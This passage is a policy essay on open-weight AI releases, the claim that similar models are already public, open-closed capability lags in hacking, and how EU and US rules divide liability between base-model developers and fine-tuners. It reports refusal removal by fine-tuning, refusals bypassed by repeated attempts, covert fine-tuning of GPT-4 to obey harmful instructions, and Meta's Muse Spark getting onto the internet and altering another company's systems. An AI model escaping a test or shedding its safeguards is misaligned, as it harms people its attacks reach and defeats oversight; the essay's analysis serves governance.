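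The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided, and most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. They thought so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

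Instead of relying on the availability claim, a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, and the study also tested this approach. OpenAI had filtered some harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the halving. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the models that had seen almost none of the dangerous material did no better than chance on some questions. The two studies used very different models, but they suggest that removing some of the dangerous material is much less effective than removing nearly all of it.

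### How the comparison entered the decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. That conclusion did not depend on what other open models could do.

The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, even if gpt-oss stayed below High. The answer depended entirely on how gpt-oss compared with other developers' open models. OpenAI found that on most tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well.

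As OpenAI described it, the comparison was an additional requirement that could have given it a reason to hold back a model that had passed the first test. OpenAI didn't use the comparison to excuse a model that had failed. That is a much more modest use of the availability claim than Anthropic's over Fable 5. OpenAI didn't say what it would have done if both gpt-oss and a rival open model had reached High.

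The first question, whether gpt-oss reached High capability, also involved a comparison. In biology, High capability means giving novices meaningful help that they wouldn't otherwise have, and OpenAI's framework measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release in July 2025 couldn't affect the answer for gpt-oss in August.

Hacking was treated differently from biology. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 there, so the evidence on hacking supports the conclusion that the model was below High but says nothing about whether open rivals were just as good. The two parts of the decision therefore rested on different evidence:

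| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Below OpenAI's High level, even after hostile fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Little better than existing open models | Yes, on most tests | No published comparison |

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They warned developers to also consider absolute risk, so that risk does not creep up over a series of open releases.

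### How good was the comparison?

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, relied on its own framework and decided without external oversight.

The first objection is well founded. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI cited them when it concluded that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio finished its outside tests too early to include them, so it compared gpt-oss with an older open model and found that gpt-oss had a small lead. OpenAI's own tests used the newer models and found a smaller lead.

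The objection about oversight is only partly right. OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and alone decided whether to release the model.

One of the reviewers' urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to measure how much an open model could help someone who also uses closed models, by answering the questions those models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the result would reveal little. That is a fair point about those questions, but it doesn't address how much using both models would help someone with a truly dangerous task.

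OpenAI also didn't give the other open models the same hostile fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what attackers could do with those models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release.

A more serious limitation is that Wallace and colleagues counted only test scores. Two models with equal scores may not be equally available to an attacker. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. For someone without access to a data centre, the release of gpt-oss may have mattered more than the scores indicate. Wallace and colleagues mention that they left out ease of use and fine-tuning.

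Petropoulos and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. By then, those companies could also cite gpt-oss as a similar model that was already public. A developer can thus use another developer's careful tests to support releasing an untested model, even though those tests provide no evidence about that model.

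### Most open releases come with far less evidence

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open models, and found that only one family had been evaluated with all four and most with none.

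This means a developer that wants to cite one of the other 36 families will usually have to test it first, but it doesn't show that those families are dangerous.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part in the tests, and Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence.

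Z.ai would have had trouble claiming that similar models were already public. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it advertised the best result of any model on one test of finding vulnerabilities, and more than twice its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting them. A developer that tells customers its model leads the field can't easily tell regulators that it adds nothing. Many companies will face this conflict because they tend to publish weights to attract users, and so they emphasize what is new.

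Publishing GLM-5.3 saved attackers a great deal of work, even if its hacking ability was already latent in its base model. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and that every improvement came from later training. It also says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected during that training. An attacker who wanted the same result from GLM-5.2 would have needed Z.ai's data, skill and computing power.

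There is no well-documented comparison like OpenAI's for Moonshot's Kimi K3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Meta's Muse Glimmer or Mistral Large 4, so it is less clear what their publishers concluded about risks that were already present. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found that it was better at offensive hacking tasks than GLM-5.2, though far behind the leading US models. Its safeguards blocked neither the development of exploits nor offensive operations.

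Those findings made Kimi K3 look unremarkable next to the leading closed models, but it was an advance over the open models that attackers could already download. After its release, the next developer could use it as a baseline.

### A comparison that expires within months

Estimates differ on how long a capability stays exclusive to closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability and reported a gap of four to seven months in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two other estimates.

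| Estimate | Subject | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as slightly wider than in autumn 2025, while AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Both can be true because models can catch up faster in one subject than in another. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't prove that the hacking gap has widened again, because it comes from different tests.

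AISI based its lower figure on 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure came from simulated attacks on computer networks, including one that would take an expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it tested fewer scenarios.

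These lags are short compared with the time it takes to write a law, or even to evaluate a model thoroughly. In July 2025, the highest-scoring open model in Epoch AI's published table was a version of Qwen3, at about 146. GPT-5, a closed model, scored 150 the following month. By April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 had reached almost 152. A developer that released the weights of a model at GPT-5's level in August 2025 would have put out a model well ahead of any other open one. If it had waited until May 2026, it could have said that an equivalent was already public. The margins of error overlap, so the exact month is uncertain.

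Developers may well be right that someone else will publish a similar model in a few months, but publishing now still makes a difference because defenders need those months. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A report on open weights by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly regarded closed models as a good guide to what open ones might later be able to do. If a developer publishes a model as capable as the best closed ones, defenders lose that warning period.

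AISI's own results suggest that the lag may not stay the same. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI says it can't predict from its measurements of earlier models whether open developers will match those advances on the same schedule. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

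An open model can also add risk when it only matches a closed model's score. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro also rarely refused, and when it did, a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. An attacker who switches from Claude to DeepSeek gains no ability on those tasks, but pays about one forty-fifth as much and no longer has to avoid detection by the developer. Comparing open models only with other open models avoids this problem, because all of them lack monitoring.

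People can also discover how capable a model is after its release. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. This result doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 added to what other models could do. But if it had added a great deal, Z.ai could no longer have withdrawn the model.

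### The EU exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some obligations, whether or not similar models are already public. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must publish each model's weights and details of its architecture and use, so much of that information should already be public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

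The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. An open-weight model therefore isn't always open-source in this sense.

The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the larger gpt-oss model, about half the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The model also has a standard open-source licence, so it probably qualifies for the exemption. If OpenAI had used three times as much compute, it would have had to provide the documentation and meet the systemic-risk duties. It could still have published the weights, but it would have had to account for how people might use them.

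A company can also start with an open model below the compute threshold and train it past the threshold. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Based on Cursor's figure for the base model's share of the total compute, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

A developer whose open model passes the threshold can't keep the exemption by pointing to an equally dangerous model that is already freely available. As with a closed model, the developer would have to show that its own model is well behind the most advanced ones, and a four-month lag is rather weak evidence of that.

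### Rules that use the best open model as a yardstick

Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to protect the weights of their systemic-risk models against theft, but the promise doesn't cover a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for Google DeepMind's security clause.

Applying the exception on the basis of a general score would be risky, because a model can be weaker overall but stronger in the subject that matters most. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scores below both Qwen3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1-0528, though again the margins of error overlap. Yet it did clearly better than either on one of OpenAI's tests of laboratory problem-solving. A careful company would therefore compare the models risk by risk before relaxing its security.

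The United States briefly had a similar rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The controls didn't apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one. They would therefore have stopped covering a closed model once any developer published the weights of a more powerful one, even a developer in a country the controls were meant to keep such weights from.

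The Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. It objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, but not to the comparison with open models. Because of the withdrawal, US officials never had to decide which open model was the best or how often to check.

Both rules concern the protection of closed weights, and a public equivalent is a good reason to relax that protection. Neither rule gives a developer permission to publish a dangerous model because another developer has already done so. If the comparison with the public model is wrong, a company that has protected its weights too loosely may never suffer a theft and can quickly improve its security, but a company that has published its weights has already given them to everyone.

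### The US review that leaves out open models

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. They were responding to suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models, and he thinks they succeeded too well. He agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they should go through the same review as closed ones.

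Meta illustrates his point. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test that the testing company had set up wrongly, and it altered another company's systems. When MacCarthy wrote in August 2026, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. Under the exclusion, Meta could avoid the review by publishing the weights, even though it couldn't reverse that release.

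The usual defence of the exclusion is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or training another model on its answers. That reply is rather weak, since a closed model's developer can notice such attempts and block the user. A better reply is that reviewers don't need to test the safeguards. They could remove the refusals first and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

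A review would also need consequences for a model that fails. MacCarthy argues that banning its published weights would help, although many people doubt a government could do this because bad actors would download them from abroad. He says most people get models from sharing sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would therefore keep a dangerous model away from ordinary companies and make it harder for others to find. He accepts that foreign companies and data centres remain a problem, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation and to require any model sold on the US market to follow its safety rules.

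Restricting a model whose weights are already public might work if the model needs a large data centre, but it would work much less well if the model fits on a laptop, because a determined user needs to find only one copy. Kapoor and colleagues similarly thought it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone, but still worth removing versions adapted to make sexual images of particular people.

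Preparing for misuse is necessary in any case. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends combining safeguards with investment in public institutions that can monitor misuse and respond to it. But a government that wants to prevent a dangerous release has to examine the model before the developer publishes it, even if the developer says a similar model is already public.

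## How should duties be divided between the maker of a base model and the firm that fine-tunes it?

The original developer should test the whole model before release, including what others could cheaply fine-tune it to do. The fine-tuner should be responsible for whatever it trained the model to do and for any safeguard it weakened. Existing law only partly divides duties this way. After an attack, the original developer can say that it couldn't foresee what others would do to its model, and the fine-tuner can make the inheritance claim that the capability was already there and it added nothing.

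The fine-tuner's claim that it added nothing and the base developer's claim that it couldn't have found the danger are rarely both true. If fine-tuning added nothing, the danger was already in the base model and its developer could have looked for it. A danger the developer really couldn't have found probably came at least partly from fine-tuning. But a regulator or court may hear from only one of the companies, and then nobody points out the contradiction.

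EU law leaves room for both the original provider and the firm that fine-tunes its model to disclaim responsibility. Orrick notes that when a modification is too small to create a new model, neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the modified version complies. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't make the change. But the developer of an open-weight model may not know that the modified version exists, in which case it would struggle to keep the documentation up to date.

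### Three ways to assign the duty

In their paper on downstream developers, Williams and colleagues compare three policies. A government could put duties directly on companies that modify models, require original developers to guard against risky modifications, or rely on guidance and liability.

Direct duties on fine-tuners would let a regulator act against them. It could require a company to test its modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, or forbid it to train on material about chemical or biological weapons. Enforcement would be difficult because there are so many fine-tuners. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Many of them probably modify nothing, but a regulator would still have to find the ones that do. The cost of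 compliance would fall hardest on small companies, and some would ignore the rules and hope not to be caught. Others would break the rules without knowing it, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

Original developers are fewer and richer than the firms that fine-tune their models. They can screen customers, watch for suspicious fine-tuning, limit how much of it a customer may do, and leave a margin in their safety cases for later improvements. Many say they already do some of this. But if the law held them responsible for every modification, they might forbid useful ones or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring use. The controls can also fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface so that it would act on harmful instructions. Most of these controls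 are also useless once the model's weights are public.

Guidance is quick to issue, but companies can ignore it. Liability can cover dangers that no rule anticipated, but injured people seldom know enough about how a model was built to prove that its developer was careless. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own for frontier AI, and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

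Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now, and that any law on original developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. They recommend waiting to impose direct duties on fine-tuners until there is evidence that modified models are causing enough harm to justify those duties.

They also sketch how such duties might work. A fine-tuner would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the fine-tuner had knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think it might have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, the use of a large amount of compute, or much better performance on tasks from a high-risk field. A covered fine-tuner would have to register, then show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

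The hypothetical security-testing firm would probably have to register, because its base model is large enough to be regulated in the EU and fine-tuning raised the model's success rate on hacking tasks from 10% to 50%. The firm might then satisfy the regulator by keeping the model on its own machines and letting only vetted staff use it.

A weakness of the sketch is that it depends on what the fine-tuner knew or had reason to believe. A company that never checks whether its training damaged the model's refusals can truthfully say it didn't know. Requiring a short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would remove most of the advantage of not checking.

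Waiting for evidence of harm is also a doubtful policy for catastrophic risks, because the first clear case could be a disaster. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verified cases of harm from modified models are scarce, possibly because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. They suggest that registration would help regulators learn what fine-tuners are doing. That is a good reason to introduce it early for the few who train models on hacking or biology.

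### Changing a model or just using it

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, rejects the inheritance claim more directly, arguing that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang sees it instead as "capability reconfiguration", which goes beyond using existing capabilities and changes the limits of a model's behaviour, its risks and its fit for a particular use.

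Zhang would build liability on five elements:

- responsibility based on who has control and the ability to act
- a duty of care that lasts through the whole fine-tuning process
- separate liability for the training data
- an objective test of whether the fine-tuner should have foreseen an expansion of capabilities
- compulsory risk disclosure and record-keeping

"Reconfiguration" overstates what happens inside a model, since the experiments on counting attempts found that one common kind of fine-tuning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. The term is more convincing as a basis for liability, because a fine-tuner could show that a capability came from the base model and still be responsible for making it more reliable or for removing a safeguard.

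The objective test of foresight would depend on what a competent fine-tuner should have expected, so it would also cover companies that avoid looking. The records would help settle disputes about what the training added. Zhang thinks the EU is already moving in this direction through its doctrine of substantial modification, and that China's rules on generative AI provide a foundation but lack a specific way to assign responsibility.

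Under Teichmann's four principles, responsibility should go to whoever controls the relevant aspect of the model, can foresee the harm, benefits from the activity, and has the skill and resources to prevent the harm. For the security-testing firm, these principles divide duties roughly as follows.

| Principle | Original developer | Security-testing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Chose the original training data and safeguards, and decided to publish the weights | Chose to train for hacking, and decides who uses the result |
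| Foreseeability | Could expect that someone would train the model for hacking | Knew, because that was its purpose |
| Benefit | Gains users and reputation, if not fees | Charges its customers |
| Capability | Can test the model in many fields | Can test hacking well, but not biology |

On hacking, all four principles assign the firm a substantial share of the responsibility. On biology, they mostly assign it to the original developer, because the firm didn't intentionally change anything in that area and lacks the expertise to run the tests. Teichmann proposes a similar division for a small company that fine-tunes an open model for a narrow use. The company might reasonably document the model's limits and test it for that use, while the original provider deals with the fundamental problems.

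The principles conflict over open weights. Teichmann explains the AI Act's lighter treatment of open models partly by control. Once the weights are public, the developer can't supervise what people do with them, so the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. That is a good reason not to make the developer monitor users, but it doesn't excuse the developer from testing the model before release, when it still had complete control and was choosing to give it up. Foreseeability and capability both support a duty to test before release.

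Teichmann doesn't rank the four principles, so they are more useful for explaining a division of duties than for settling a dispute over one. A company will naturally stress whichever principle places the duty on someone else.

### When the original developer is out of reach

Suppose the firm's base model came from a company in a country whose government won't cooperate. The company has published the weights but has done no safety tests that anyone can check, and it doesn't respond to inquiries. Imposing duties on the original developer or threatening to sue it would achieve nothing in this case.

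Direct duties on the fine-tuner would still work, but Williams and colleagues' sketch covers a fine-tuner only if the original model is within the scope of the law. If the foreign developer's model falls outside that scope, so does every version made from it, including the dangerous ones. A regulator could close this gap by asking whether the base model would be covered if its developer were local.

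Zhang's proposal would hold the firm responsible for what it changed, but it is less clear who would be responsible for the biological knowledge the firm did not change. Teichmann's principles have a similar difficulty, because control and benefit would place responsibility on the firm, while capability would place it on a developer that will never do the work.

Williams and colleagues advise fine-tuners to modify only models whose developers provide technical documentation, accept incident reports and have responsible-use policies. Making this advice compulsory would help. A regulator could require anyone who sells a version of an undocumented model either to find a full evaluation of the base model or to pay for one. Small companies can share the cost. If the 400 invoice firms from the earlier example split one $250,000 evaluation, each would pay $625. A company that couldn't find partners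 could choose a different base model.

### The fine-tuner as manufacturer

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives the inheritance claim a formal role. It expressly covers software and applies to products that enter the market or first go into use from 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that a company was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely.

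Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Under Article 11, that person escapes liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. The fine-tuner therefore has a defense if it can prove that it inherited the defect.

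Whether the security-testing firm made a substantial modification depends on which test applies. The directive takes the meaning of "substantial modification" from product safety law and uses its own definition only where that law sets no threshold. Hacker and Holweg argue that the relevant safety law is the AI Act, so their own test for who becomes a provider, which also checks for increased risk, should also decide who becomes a manufacturer.

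| Possible test | Is the firm a manufacturer by modification? |
|---|---|
| The Commission's one-third compute test | Almost certainly not, since it used 1% |
| Hacker and Holweg's test | Probably, because the model succeeds five times as often on one attempt |
| The directive's own definition | Probably, unless the original developer's risk assessment foresaw the change |

The exception in the last row could have the odd effect that a developer's careful testing helps the firm avoid becoming a manufacturer. If the developer had tested what would happen when someone trained its model for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the firm could say that the developer had foreseen the change, so the modification would not be substantial.

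Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own interface has presumably consented, so it can't escape liability by saying that the defect arose after it supplied the model. An open-weight licence that permits modification might also count as consent. If so, a developer could be liable for defects in thousands of versions it has never seen. If not, a developer gets more protection by publishing the weights than by keeping them closed, even though a closed model is easier to supervise.

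The fine-tuning firm might count as a manufacturer even without the rule on modifiers, because the term includes anyone who develops a product, even for their own use, or who puts their own name on one. A company that sells a fine-tuned model under its own brand fits that description. On a plain reading, it then can't use the defence about unaffected parts, which is available only to those who are manufacturers because they modified a product. A court might instead decide that the rule on modifiers takes priority because it is more specific.

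The result changes again if a court treats the base model as a component of the firm's product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective component it built in, as well as for its own mistakes. The firm could not then avoid liability to the injured person by arguing that it inherited the defect, although it could try to recover the money from the base model's developer. The developer, in turn, has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. Whether the firm has a good defence could therefore depend on whether a court calls the fine-tuned model a modified product or a new product with an old component.

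An unreachable developer matters less under these rules than under the AI Act, because the importer of a defective product from outside the EU is also liable. The importer is whoever places the product on the EU market. If the security-testing firm were the first to supply a foreign model there commercially, it could be liable for defects it did not cause. If the foreign developer had already made the model available in the EU as part of its business, the firm wouldn't be the importer. That would be true even if the developer offered the weights free of charge, though the directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

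These rules cover only some of the harm that an AI model could do. People can claim for death, injury, lost private data and damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for work. If the firm's model helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its servers. It would have to rely on national law and usually prove fault. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier to prove.

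### What is a "part" of a model?

The defence that a fault lies in a part the modifier didn't affect suits machines. If a garage fits new brakes to a car and the steering fails, the garage can show that it never touched the steering. But ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in a model slightly, in which case the fine-tuner can't point to a part it never touched.

Some fine-tuning does leave the original weights untouched. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small addition. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the modified model uses

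W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The fine-tuner can store the addition in a separate file and switch it on or off.

A fine-tuner could then argue that the base model is an unaffected part, since its file is identical to the one the original developer published. But the addition is active whenever the model answers, and it can remove refusals or improve the model's hacking ability, as ordinary fine-tuning can. The fine-tuner can also add BA to W once and save the result as a single file, which changes the stored weights but not what the model computes. If "part" meant a set of weights, liability would depend on whether the fine-tuner saved one file or two.

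A part is better understood as something the model does. The security-testing firm's fine-tuning obviously affects hacking. It may not affect biology, if the firm can show that the model's answers and refusals in that field are unchanged. Under this reading, the fine-tuner has more to do, because it must test behaviour it never meant to change, but both kinds of fine-tuning would be treated alike. No court has yet had the chance to choose between these readings.

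Hacker and Holweg's approach to causation would produce much the same result. If the unmodified model doesn't generate the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, they would hold only the modifier liable. If it does, the original provider would be liable. If the modifier made an existing risk worse, both may be liable, and the injured person could claim the full amount from either.

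This test is difficult to apply to rare failures. Suppose a base model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the fine-tuned version does so once in 100. A tester who tries the base model 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the answer (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and might wrongly blame only the fine-tuner. Both companies contributed, but measuring each one's share would take many thousands of attempts.

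The comparison is impossible if the original model has disappeared. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of unmodified base models, which would be practical because even the largest take up only terabytes. If a provider hadn't deposited its model, a court could presume that the fault was in the base model until the provider showed otherwise, which it could do by giving evidence in confidence to a neutral expert. This presumption would need new legislation and would be hard to use against a developer beyond the court's reach, although it might help a fine-tuner facing a claim alone.

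The two companies can agree by contract who bears the final cost, but the directive doesn't let them use a contract to limit what an injured person can claim. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would treat the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. An open-weight developer might use that exception to shift responsibility to the fine-tuner, much as a fine-tuner uses the inheritance claim to shift it to the developer. The draft also allows courts to hold several companies in the chain liable together, which would limit the effect of such blame-shifting if courts applied it to both companies.

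### Late governments and older models

A directive requires governments to put it into national law, and until they do, people generally can't enforce it directly against a company. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, and published its new act on 27 October.

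Governments generally can't make the rules stricter or looser, but they can choose whether to allow one defence that suits original developers. Under this defence, a company normally escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany allows it for most products, while Finland excludes it. A developer that argues nobody could have known what fine-tuning would bring out might therefore succeed in Germany but not in Finland. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the developer knew, it will get weaker as researchers publish more about what fine-tuning can do.

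Germany's act may also make the inheritance claim easier to check. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts can order both the defendant and third parties, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence. Someone suing only the fine-tuner could therefore ask for the original developer's test results. However, third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court doesn't then presume that the product was defective, as it would if the defendant refused.

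Many early cases will involve a base model that was on the market before 9 December 2026 and a version that someone modified later. The original developer will generally face the old rules and the modifier the new ones. Injured people will then have a reason to sue the modifier, even when most of the danger came from the base model.

### Relying on another company's tests

A fine-tuner shouldn't have to repeat good work the original developer has already done. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the original developer test its model with standard benchmarks and publish the results, and that the fine-tuner test the modified version in the setting where people will use it. The safety-case margin that Williams and colleagues describe would also help. If the original developer had shown that its model would stay acceptably safe up to a 30% success rate on hacking tasks, a fine-tuner whose version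 reached 20% could rely on that work, but the security-testing firm, whose version reached 50%, could not.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows a narrow form of reliance. If a company judges that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk, it can do without independent outside evaluators for that risk. It still has to assess the risk itself. To qualify, it must:

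- foresee no materially different way for its model to cause the harm
- score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- know of no difference in the model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk

The reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, and the company must understand well enough how that model works and what protects it. These conditions prevent a chain of comparisons that leads back to an untested product, as happened with the hip implants. They also mean that a model isn't acceptable just because it is no riskier than a dangerous rival.

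The code assumes that a company has the necessary insight into a reference model it built itself. An outsider usually can't show that it has this insight. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model sees its answers but not its weights. Someone who fine-tunes an open model has the weights and can run the benchmarks, but often doesn't know what was in the training data, which safeguards the developer tried, or the results of the developer's unpublished tests. The rule therefore mostly helps large developers release updates of their own models.

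Fine-tuners that train a smaller model past the EU's compute threshold, as Cursor may have done with Composer 2, may also have no assessment of the base model to rely on. Moonshot may never have had to carry out the assessment that would make its base model, Kimi K2.5, a reference model. Without that assessment, Cursor could not rely on Kimi K2.5 as a reference model, however much information Moonshot shared.

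Where a full assessment exists, fine-tuners still need access to it. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to require original developers to give fine-tuners the documentation they need. A developer could do this without publishing its most sensitive results, by telling the fine-tuner which risks it had tested, how far the model could improve before the test results stopped applying, and which changes would invalidate them.
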